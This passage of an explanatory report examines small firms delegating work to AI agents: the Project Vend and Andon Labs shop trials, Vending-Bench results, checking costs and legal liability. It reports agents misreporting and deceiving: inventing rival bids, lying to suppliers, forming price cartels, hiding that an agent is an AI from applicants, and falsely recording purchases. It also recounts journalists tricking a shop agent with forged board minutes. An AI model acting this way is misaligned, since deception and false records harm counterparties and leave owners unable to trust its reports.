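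Better models don't automatically make products more dependable, however. One team kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break an agent whose instructions and tests had been tuned to the old model. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark to rerun after such a change and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. A small firm can do even less to check an upgrade. A plumber who has spent three months learning which jobs an agent handles well may have to start again after a software update, possibly without knowing that the model has changed.

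## What happened when agents ran shops

Since early 2025, AI agents have run vending machines, a gift shop and a café with real money. The vending machines lost money at first but had few loss-making weeks by the end of that year, while the gift shop spent about $40,000 of its $100,000 in five months. People did all the physical work. They also controlled some purchases and at least one dismissal, so the agents had less operational authority than "AI-run" suggests.

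### Project Vend's first month

The AI company Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month in spring 2025.

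Claudius chose the products, set prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on the office messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and send emails. The emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler, so Claudius couldn't order from an outside supplier by itself.

The shop lost money, mainly through bad pricing. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

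Customers also got discounts just by asking. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. An owner would soon correct an office manager who kept reversing a decision like that, but telling Claudius again had no lasting effect. The model couldn't process the shop's whole history at once and relied on its own notes.

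At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and then told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal the next day. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

### Better tools and a lenient supervisor

Anthropic published results from a second phase in December, in another report titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models or the engineers' time.

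The software had also improved. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts these checks among its most effective changes. Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment system, so a person still checked every purchase, and purchasing stayed at level 2 on the delegation scale.

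Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash. Cash also made an arithmetic error in one message, where it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

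Anthropic changed the model, the software and the instructions together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The customers changed too, as staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Judging by the individual errors, showing the agent what each item cost should reduce below-cost sales whichever model is in use, and ordinary shop software could block them. Cash is evidence that adding more AI isn't enough, since it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A small firm could have the same problem if it used a second agent to approve the first one's decisions and save the owner's time.

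Claudius was still fairly easy to fool after it got the new model and the new procedures. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee intervened. After a report of shoplifting, it offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences against manipulation, so a company that did add them might do better.

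*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next trading experiment was a marketplace rather than a third phase of the shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". He gave no financial accounts to support this.

### Journalists as customers

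Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested the setups from both phases in their newsroom in late 2025, and the agent's business went bankrupt. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalists talked it into a kind of socialist revolution in which it gave away snacks and the PlayStation. One reporter also showed it forged board minutes suspending the supervising agent's power to approve decisions.

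An Andon Labs agent called Vendo resisted similar tricks in 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked it to buy supplies for conference attendees. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a request backed by a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead. It also refused when a journalist told it to terminate itself and hand control to a person. An agent probably shouldn't take that order from a customer, but its owner needs a way to stop it without its agreement, such as cutting off its access to the bank account.

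Vendo kept poor track of its work. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost several orders, recorded items as bought that it hadn't bought, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. The plumbing firm's 400 monthly messages come to about 18 per working day, so its agent would usually have fewer requests to handle at once, except perhaps on the first freezing morning of winter. But false records would make the owner's Friday review unreliable at any volume.

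### A gift shop and a café

Andon Labs' first real businesses were vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. In April 2026 the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of it. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access. It chose the shop's products and furnishings, set prices, found contractors and hired two full-time workers after phone interviews. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

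The first weeks went poorly. Luna missed a shift when scheduling staff, so the shop had no workers on its second day. By an early count in Particle News, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth. Rent was about $7,500 a month. Visitors found many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Five months after the opening, a reporter from the news site SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to pick up a telephone to order a soda called Olipop from Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes his article, gives the remaining budget as $60,000.

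The true loss is probably more than $40,000. Rent would come to $37,500 over five months, so if that came out of the budget, sales must have covered nearly all of the wages, stock and AI fees. But the reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the AI model alone, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the shop's costs from another account.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. In Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes harder questions to a "Board". The SFGate reporter thought that people had to rubber-stamp any decision. A shop worker told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna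 also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

The clearest case of shared authority is a dismissal in August 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the workers had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. Luna then recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Their involvement puts the dismissal at level 2, despite the headlines.

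Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same April. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, managed it, and human baristas made the coffee. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

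| Trial | Model | What people did | Money | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase, about a month in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Restocked, acted as wholesaler | Lost money | Discounts on request, invented details |
| Project Vend, second phase, to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Restocked, checked purchases, settled disputes | Few loss-making weeks | Easily fooled |
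| Wall Street Journal, late 2025 | Setups from both phases | Tried to trick the agent | Bankrupt | Gave away its stock |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch | Staffed the shop, reviewed a dismissal | $100,000 down to $60,000 in five months | Unwanted stock, scheduling errors |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Gemini | Made and served the food and drink | Over $5,700 in sales by early May | Unusable ingredients |

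Other owners may soon run such trials. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its own system that gives agents access to a company's email, phone and bank account. It is an early research release with a waiting list.

### A simulated year of vending

Comparing models in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also tests them in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version, in which each task was simple but agents often got worse over a long run. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. It also deals with late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who try to cheat it. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs.

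Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. Since every model runs the same simulated business, these results are better evidence than Project Vend that improved models run shops better. But progress hasn't been steady, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored below the older Opus 4.7.

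Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000. Even the record is only about 18% of that, though the estimate doesn't come from a person playing the simulation. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer simulation with several vending sites, points out that a final balance also reveals little about why an agent did well or badly.

Agents can raise their balance by cheating. Opus 5 set its record while inventing bids from rival suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In a separate contest, three agents ran competing machines and could email one another. According to an account quoted in Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and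 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

Less honest agents don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and that the testers found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, though it still joined price cartels. Fable 5 was less honest than Opus 4.8 but lost to it in direct competition. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote, and in further tests it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

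Some of this behaviour may be specific to simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. But the model had also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" before proposing it later in the same run. Agents have shown milder dishonesty in real businesses. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, when Luna was hiring for Andon Market, it didn't tell some applicants that it was an AI because it thought this would hurt its chances of hiring them. A plumbing firm that tells an agent to cut supply costs and checks only the costs could find that the agent has been lying to suppliers.

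### How an ordinary firm differs

The trials were easier than running a real small firm in several ways. Vending machines sell simple goods, and a customer who gets the wrong drink loses a few dollars, whereas a plumber who misses a visit can leave a family without heating. Anthropic and Andon Labs could absorb the losses, and their engineers rewrote instructions and added tools when something went wrong. The customers were often curious or amused, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market as part store and part social experiment. An established firm, by contrast, has regular customers who would leave after a few bad experiences.

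Other features made the trials harder. Some customers spent their working day trying to bankrupt the shops, which few businesses face, though fake invoices and false refund claims are common. The agents also had to decide what to sell, which is difficult for people too, and Luna had to design a shop, hire its staff and find customers from scratch. Without a similar shop run by a human, nobody can tell how much of the shop's loss came from Luna and how much from a poor business idea. The plumbing firm already has customers, known suppliers and a price list, and its owner doesn't need an agent to decide what it sells.

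For a firm like that, the second phase of Project Vend is more relevant than the gift shop. Most of the expensive errors in the trials came from open-ended choices about prices, stock and favours to customers. An agent that books jobs at listed prices, can't give discounts and pays only for goods the firm has ordered would have few chances to repeat those errors. It could still enter false records or lose track of requests, as Vendo did. The owner and office manager of a 12-person firm would also have to set the agent's limits and adjust them when they failed, which engineers at Anthropic and Andon Labs did over several months.

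## What delegation costs a small firm in setup, checking and errors

An agent that pays the plumbing firm's 120 monthly supplier bills might earn the firm about $200 a month if the office manager checks every payment, and lose it $120 a month if nobody does. These illustrative figures show how mistakes, and the time spent looking for them, can cost more than the software. Setup is the other large cost, but software companies are now removing much of it by building agents into products that small firms already use. This will probably lead firms to adopt agents faster than they allow agents to act without approval.

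### When an agent pays for itself

Delegating a task pays when the labour saved is worth more than the vendor's fee, the setup cost spread over its useful life, the time people spend checking and the expected loss from errors that slip through. For a firm with N transactions a month, the monthly gain is:

G = N × [wt − qwc − eL(1 − qd)] − F − S/M

An hour of staff time costs w. The agent saves t hours on each transaction. The firm checks a share q of transactions, and each check takes c hours. The agent's error rate is e, a checker catches a share d of the errors, and each error that gets through costs L on average. The monthly fee is F, and setup costs S and lasts M months.

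Suppose each bill takes the office manager 10 minutes and her time costs $40 an hour. Handing over all 120 monthly bills saves 20 hours, or $800 a month. The agent costs $100 a month, and a $2,400 setup that lasts two years adds $100 a month. Checking a bill before payment takes three minutes, so checking all of them costs $240 a month. An error costs $300, and she catches 80% of errors.

An agent that gets 2% of bills wrong makes 2.4 errors a month. With full checking, an average of 0.48 errors get through and cost $144, leaving the firm a gain of $216. With no checking, the errors cost $720 and the firm loses $120.

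| Agent's error rate | Monthly gain if she checks every bill | Monthly gain if she checks none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | −$1,200 |
| 2% | $216 | −$120 |
| 1% | $288 | $240 |
| 0.5% | $324 | $420 |
| 0.1% | $353 | $564 |

Checking a bill costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × $300 × e, so checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 0.83%. The general threshold is wc/(dL), so it depends heavily on what a mistake costs. For a customer reply that takes 30 seconds to check and costs $20 when it is wrong, the threshold is about 2%. If an error in a supplier bill cost $3,000, the threshold would be 0.08%. An agent that was right 99% of the time would have an error rate slightly above the threshold for ordinary bills, so checking them would still save money. No test has shown whether agents are that reliable on ten-minute office tasks.

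The owner can also check only some of the bills. Say the 100 routine bills from known suppliers contain 0.6 errors a month and the other 20 contain 1.8. Checking those 20 costs $40 and leaves errors that cost $288, for a gain of $272. This gain is larger than the gain from full checking, although the agent is no more accurate. This approach works only if the owner knows which bills the agent tends to get wrong, and learning that takes a few months of checking everything.

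If the office manager gets 1% of bills wrong when she pays them by hand, her errors already cost $360 a month. Replacing her with an unchecked agent that gets 2% wrong would then gain $240 instead of losing $120. Her own error rate doesn't affect when checking the agent stops being worth the money, but how carefully she checks does. If she grows careless because nearly every bill is right, and catches only half of the errors, checking every bill from an agent with a 2% error rate leaves no gain.

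The labour saving is worth money only if the firm can use the hours. With full checking, the office manager gets back 14 hours a month, which is too little to cut a job. If half of those hours go to useful work, such as chasing overdue invoices, they are worth $280, and the firm loses $64 a month after the other costs. NFIB's *Small Business and Technology* (2025), a lobby group's survey of 521 small employers, found that 98% of owners who used AI had seen no change in their number of employees. Most of them evidently take any gain as time rather than as a smaller wage bill.

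An average loss of $300 per error can also include a rare, much larger loss. For example, nine errors that cost $50 each and one that costs $2,550 average $300. An owner with little cash might keep checking even when the error rate is well below 0.8% to avoid a large loss, especially if no vendor or insurer would cover it.

### Setup costs favour larger firms

A firm with ten times as many bills can often use the same setup. In the table, only the number of bills changes, while the 2% error rate and full checking stay the same.

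| | 50 bills | 120 bills | 1,200 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $333 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Fee and setup | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Checking | $100 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Errors that get through | $60 | $144 | $1,440 |
| Monthly gain | −$27 | $216 | $3,960 |
| Gain per bill | −$0.53 | $1.80 | $3.30 |

The firm breaks even at 58 bills a month. If the number of bills is proportional to staff, a plumbing firm with five employees falls short of that, and most American employers have fewer than 10. Some vendors charge by volume, which narrows the gap. If the fee rose tenfold along with the bills, the largest firm would still gain $2.55 on each bill. It would also get back 140 hours a month, nearly a full-time job, so it could save that money by hiring one fewer person.

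Small firms are also more exposed if the setup doesn't last. If model changes forced the owner to redo the setup every year, the plumbing firm's gain would fall from $216 to $116 a month, while the effect on the largest firm would be negligible.

In *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), OpenAI argues instead that AI lowers the fixed costs of running a business. That is plausible for a chatbot, which can help with a contract or an advertisement on the first day. But an agent with access to the bank account and supplier records adds its own fixed cost before it saves anything.

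### What makes setup expensive

The best international evidence on these costs comes from an unrepresentative OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports 2,018 responses from 12 countries, including only 23 from the United States. Respondents could name up to three barriers to using digital tools. The most common was maintenance costs, including software and technical services, which 39% named. Another 38% named lack of time for training, 37% hardware and 23% the cost of training. All the firms were customers of online platforms, so firms with fewer digital tools probably face higher barriers.

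Many firms that don't use AI never consider these costs. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the state's results from the Census Bureau's AI supplement. Among businesses with no plans to adopt AI, the most common reason was that it was "not applicable", and the second was a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. The two answers may overlap, since a plumber who thinks of AI as a writing tool could reasonably call it irrelevant because he doesn't know that an agent can match bills to jobs.

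NFIB's survey shows a similar pattern for new technology in general. Of the employers that had introduced none in two years, 25% said nothing on the market would meaningfully improve their business, and only 7% found new technology too complicated. The cost was too high for 20%, so lower prices alone wouldn't persuade most of these employers.

A firm that goes ahead may find that its records aren't ready. The *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), a G7 document, reports that many small firms lack data that AI can use and struggle to choose uses and estimate returns. In the OECD's survey, 22% of firms used only basic tools such as email and office software. In an earlier OECD survey, summarized by the small-business network INSME, 52% of retailers had digitalized most of their activities, compared with 15% of food and beverage businesses. If the plumbing firm's suppliers leave paper delivery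 notes in the van, someone has to photograph and file them before an agent can check a bill against them.

The records also have to be in programs that the agent can reach. Koch and Wellbrock argue that much office work takes place across several programs, as people copy data from one to another, compare records and prepare replies. They think it is often harder to find someone who understands both the firm's processes and its software than to get access to a good model. In the OECD's survey, however, fewer firms complained about tools that don't connect than about regulation, which 13% named. That may be because few had tried to connect their tools. About three-quarters of the AI users relied on standard tools for isolated tasks, and only 3.6% had agents.

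That 3.6% is about half the share that the British government found among AI users in early 2025. About three-quarters of the OECD's answers to this question came from Japan, so the figure is weak evidence about American firms. Still, the assumption that a fifth of American AI users now have an agent looks optimistic by comparison, unless the products released during 2026 have raised adoption.

Most small firms also have no IT department to do the work. Koch and Wellbrock's minimum set of controls for an agent has 14 items, including a register of agents, a technical owner, a record of the agent's actions and a way to shut it off. In the plumbing firm, the owner and the office manager would have to handle all 14. The firm would also have to decide which accounts the agent can open. Only 13% of the OECD's respondents regularly reviewed even their staff's access to information.

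OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* found that no more than a third of small and medium-sized firms using generative AI were training staff or setting internal guidelines. Bove's *Goldman Sachs says small businesses are embracing AI* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the owners in the bank's survey said they would benefit from more training and help with implementation. They named a lack of technical expertise, difficulty choosing tools and data privacy as barriers.

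### What hands-on help costs

OpenAI has begun to pay for some of this help. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with America's SBDC, a national network of small-business advice centres, to train local advisers. OpenAI's *Helping small businesses put AI to work* acknowledges that "figuring out where to start takes time too". On November 23 the company launched a larger programme, OpenWorks, which offers free in-person help. *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers 20 American cities and gives participating firms three free months of ChatGPT Business.

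OpenAI expects each local expert to spend four full days a month with businesses, along with some community work. At the maximum stipend of $8,000, a day of help costs up to $2,000. If a firm had to pay for one day itself, that would be about $83 a month over two years, close to the $100 in the example. Many firms would need more than a day to connect an agent to their accounts and learn to supervise it.

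The programme would have to grow much larger to affect national figures. OpenAI is still recruiting its first partners, according to its *OpenWorks* page. Even if it found 50 partners for each city, and each helped four different firms a month, they would reach 48,000 firms a year, or less than 1% of American employers with fewer than 100 people. The projects on offer, such as launching an advertising campaign or building a tool for staff, also needn't involve an agent that acts alone.

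### Faster decisions, but not always newer systems

Small firms do have one clear advantage in that one person can decide. The plumbing firm's owner can buy an agent, change how the firm handles bills and tell the only employee affected, all in one day. About three-quarters of the firms in the OECD's survey had fewer than 10 employees or were self-employed people. Of the barriers listed, they were least likely to name a hierarchical, risk-averse organization and second least likely to name resistance from management.

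An owner who is the only decision-maker can approve an agent in five minutes, but may also have to spend three evenings setting it up. That time may be worth far more than $40 an hour.

The idea that small firms have few old systems to replace is less convincing. In NFIB's survey, about half of employers said their most sophisticated technology generally lasts more than five years. Asked about their attitude to new technology, 29% chose "if the current stuff works, why mess with it", as did 33% of those with fewer than 10 employees. Firms with few old systems may also have few systems of any kind, which leaves an agent little to work on.

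The smallest firms that use AI seem to benefit at least as much as others. Among the Japanese firms in the OECD's survey, 33% of the self-employed and 31% of firms with fewer than 10 employees reported a significant or transformational effect, compared with 22% of medium-sized firms. These figures are based on owners' impressions, and most of the tools were off-the-shelf products that needed little setup. Still, the figures suggest that the smallest firms would gain from agents that were just as easy to set up.

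### Agents inside software the firm already has

Setup can be easy when an agent is built into software the firm already uses, because the agent starts with the records it needs. The accounting program holds the bills and the supplier list, and the booking program holds the calendar. AI often reaches small firms this way. In NFIB's survey, 44% of owners who used AI said it had come inside products they were already using.

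Square, which sells payment and shop software, released an agent called Squaremates to sellers in the United States on November 12, 2026. It is now the main way they use Square's control panel when they sign in, so they don't have to find, buy or install it. FinWave Japan's *Square、AIエージェント「Squaremates」を米加盟店に一般提供、MCPとCLIも公開* (2026) reports that it costs nothing extra, although Square doesn't yet offer it to sellers with its multi-account service.

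Squaremates can find customers who have stopped coming and create a discount to win them back, change prices across a whole catalogue, or draw up a cheaper staff schedule. A feature still in testing builds an order on a supplier's website and leaves it for the seller to complete. Square says the seller "decides what goes ahead", so most of this work stays at level 1 or 2 on the delegation scale, although a seller who asks for a bulk price change may not check every price.

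In July 2026 Square also automatically enrolled eligible sellers in integrations that share their menus and opening hours with AI platforms, with no setup or fee, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). A software company can thus change what thousands of firms use without their owners making a choice, which no seller of computers could do in the 1980s. These listings don't delegate any of the sellers' decisions, however.

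Intuit's accounting program QuickBooks has 7 million business users. When its AI notices a recurring task, such as pulling a report every Monday, it asks permission to take the task over. Intuit tells customers, "Say yes once, and it handles it from there." Pulling a weekly report involves no operational authority because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. One-time approval to send invoices would put an agent at level 3.

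Built-in agents aren't always free or available to everyone. *Overview of Intuit AI in QuickBooks Online 2026* (Akhtar, 2026) notes that features vary with the subscription, the region and the stage of the rollout. *QuickBooks 2026 Price Increases* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that Intuit raised its prices in May 2026, by as much as $600 a year on its Advanced plan. That is up to $50 a month, a quarter of the fee and setup cost in the example. A firm on that plan pays the increase whether or not it uses the AI, so leaving an agent switched off wouldn't lower its subscription bill.

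Several other companies released similar products within a few weeks. AdValorem sells AI guides to small firms, and its *Free Industry Reports* lists a scheduling agent from the personnel software company Rippling that builds hourly rosters from sales forecasts and labour budgets. It also lists a free assistant that Salesforce added to two of its plans for small businesses. Other products on the list have much tighter limits. A ChatGPT plug-in for the accounting program FreshBooks can read a firm's books but not change them, and the online bank Novo's agent prepares tasks but doesn't move money until the owner approves.

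A built-in agent still works best inside its own product. If the plumbing firm keeps jobs in one program and bills in another, neither program's agent can easily check whether a part was delivered to the right job. Connectors reduce this problem. Square's connector lets a seller link an outside AI assistant to the account once, and the assistant can then answer questions and make changes within set limits. But someone at the firm still has to choose the assistant and link the other programs.

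Removing the fee and setup cost would make agents worthwhile for many more firms. In the earlier example, the firm with 50 bills would gain $173 a month with full checking instead of losing $27. The share of small firms that have an agent could therefore jump within a year or two, faster than it would if firms bought agents separately.

It would do much less to persuade owners to stop checking, because the threshold wc/(dL) doesn't depend on the fee or the setup cost. Even with a free agent that gets 2% of bills wrong, the plumbing firm gains $416 a month if the office manager checks every bill and only $80 if she checks none. Better software could even prolong checking. If it shows the bill, the order and past payments side by side, and cuts a check from three minutes to one, checking remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below 0.3%. Built-in agents will bring level 3 sooner mainly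 if they make fewer mistakes. That is plausible because each one handles a narrow job with records already in order, and its vendor can test it across many firms' accounts.

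## Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

A small firm usually pays for its agent's mistakes. It generally has to keep the promises the agent makes, the software company owes it little, and its bank gives it less protection than it gives households. Insurers are starting to sell cover for agents' errors, but one of the few policies aimed at small firms whose agents handle payments doesn't start until January 2027.

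Two errors at the plumbing firm show who bears the losses. In one, an agent handling customer enquiries offers a boiler replacement for $1,900 when it is listed at $2,900, and the customer accepts. In the other, a fraudster copies a known supplier's bill, changes the bank details and asks for $480. The agent pays the bill because it is under the owner's $500 limit, and the firm still owes the real supplier $480.

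### Whether the firm has to honour the price

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a 1999 model law that covers automated contracts, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that this definition covers far more than AI, including ordinary web forms for subscriptions.

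Section 14 of the Act, as it appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), lets two such programs make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person. The customer who accepts $1,900 therefore probably has a contract, and the owner can't escape it by proving that nobody at the firm saw the quote. New York firms are in much the same position, because the federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the business.

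Section 10's rules on errors mostly protect the customer. Someone who by mistake orders ten radiators instead of one from the firm's agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. A firm can't remove this right in its terms, so its agent should repeat each order and ask the customer to confirm it. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the right as also covering purchases by a buyer's own agent, but the Act's wording refers to a person's error in dealing with someone else's agent. Neither reading helps a firm whose own agent quoted the wrong price.

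To get out of a contract its agent made by mistake, the firm has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts can release a party from a contract because of its own serious error, most often when the other side knew or should have known about it. A customer quoted $19 for a new boiler would know something was wrong, but one quoted $1,900 could reasonably think the firm was cheap. Plausible errors are therefore harder to escape than absurd ones, and also harder for an owner to spot in a Friday review.

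The owner could avoid the problem by stating on every quote that the price isn't final until the office confirms it. That would protect the firm, but the office would once more have to approve each sale, which would return the agent to level 2.

### What the Air Canada case decided

The best-known ruling on a promise made by an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

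Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

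The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, not contract. Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and he had reasonably relied on its answer. A firm that tested its agent carefully might therefore have a better defence than Air Canada. That defence wouldn't help the plumbing firm if the customer sued for breach of contract, where care is usually irrelevant. If the firm refused to do the work and another plumber charged $2,900, the firm could owe the customer the $1,000 difference.

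Moffatt isn't a strong precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also never gave the tribunal the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The chatbot only answered questions, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat an agent that took a booking. There still seems to be no leading American ruling on that point. Even so, the result matches what section 14 implies, and few lawyers would advise a small firm to repeat Air Canada's argument.

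### Recovering the loss from the software company

The firm could try to pass the $1,000 on to the company that sold it the agent. Business software contracts commonly provide the product "as is" and cap the seller's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms both used such a cap in 2025. For an agent that costs $100 a month, the cap would be $1,200.

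The cap is high enough to cover either of the plumbing firm's errors, but the firm would first have to show that the seller broke a promise. If the seller never promised accurate output, it hasn't broken its contract when the agent misquotes a boiler. If the agent came as part of a booking program, the firm probably has no contract with the company that built the model. Hiring a lawyer to pursue a claim would also cost more than $480.

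The Future of Privacy Forum says courts might find terms that put all responsibility on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce them. That argument tends to work better for consumers than for businesses, because courts expect businesses to read what they sign.

European law gives businesses little more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets people claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A Dutch plumbing company therefore couldn't use it to recover a payment to a fraudster or the shortfall on a bad quote. It would have to rely on its contract, as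 an American firm would.

### Recovering the money from the bank

American banks owe households more protection than they owe businesses. Under Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days usually loses at most $50. The rule covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

For most transfers from a business account, state versions of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code apply instead. The bank bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer unless it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer. The plumbing firm's owner gave the agent access to the account and told it to pay bills, so the bank would have a strong argument that the firm authorized the $480 payment. The fraudster's bank can generally rely on the account number, even if the name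 on the payment is the real supplier's, unless it knows the two don't match.

A consumer might be no better protected. If a consumer gives someone access to an account, Regulation E doesn't treat that person's transfers as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Banks and courts could well apply that exception to a household's AI agent.

The firm would also have borne the loss if the office manager had paid the false bill, but an agent can repeat the error many times before anyone notices. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how one badly calibrated vision system could pass a whole run of defective products, so that a single fault leads to thousands of claims. If one firm's agent pays a false bill, the fraudster can likewise send it to every other firm that uses the same agent.

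### Proof of what the owner authorized

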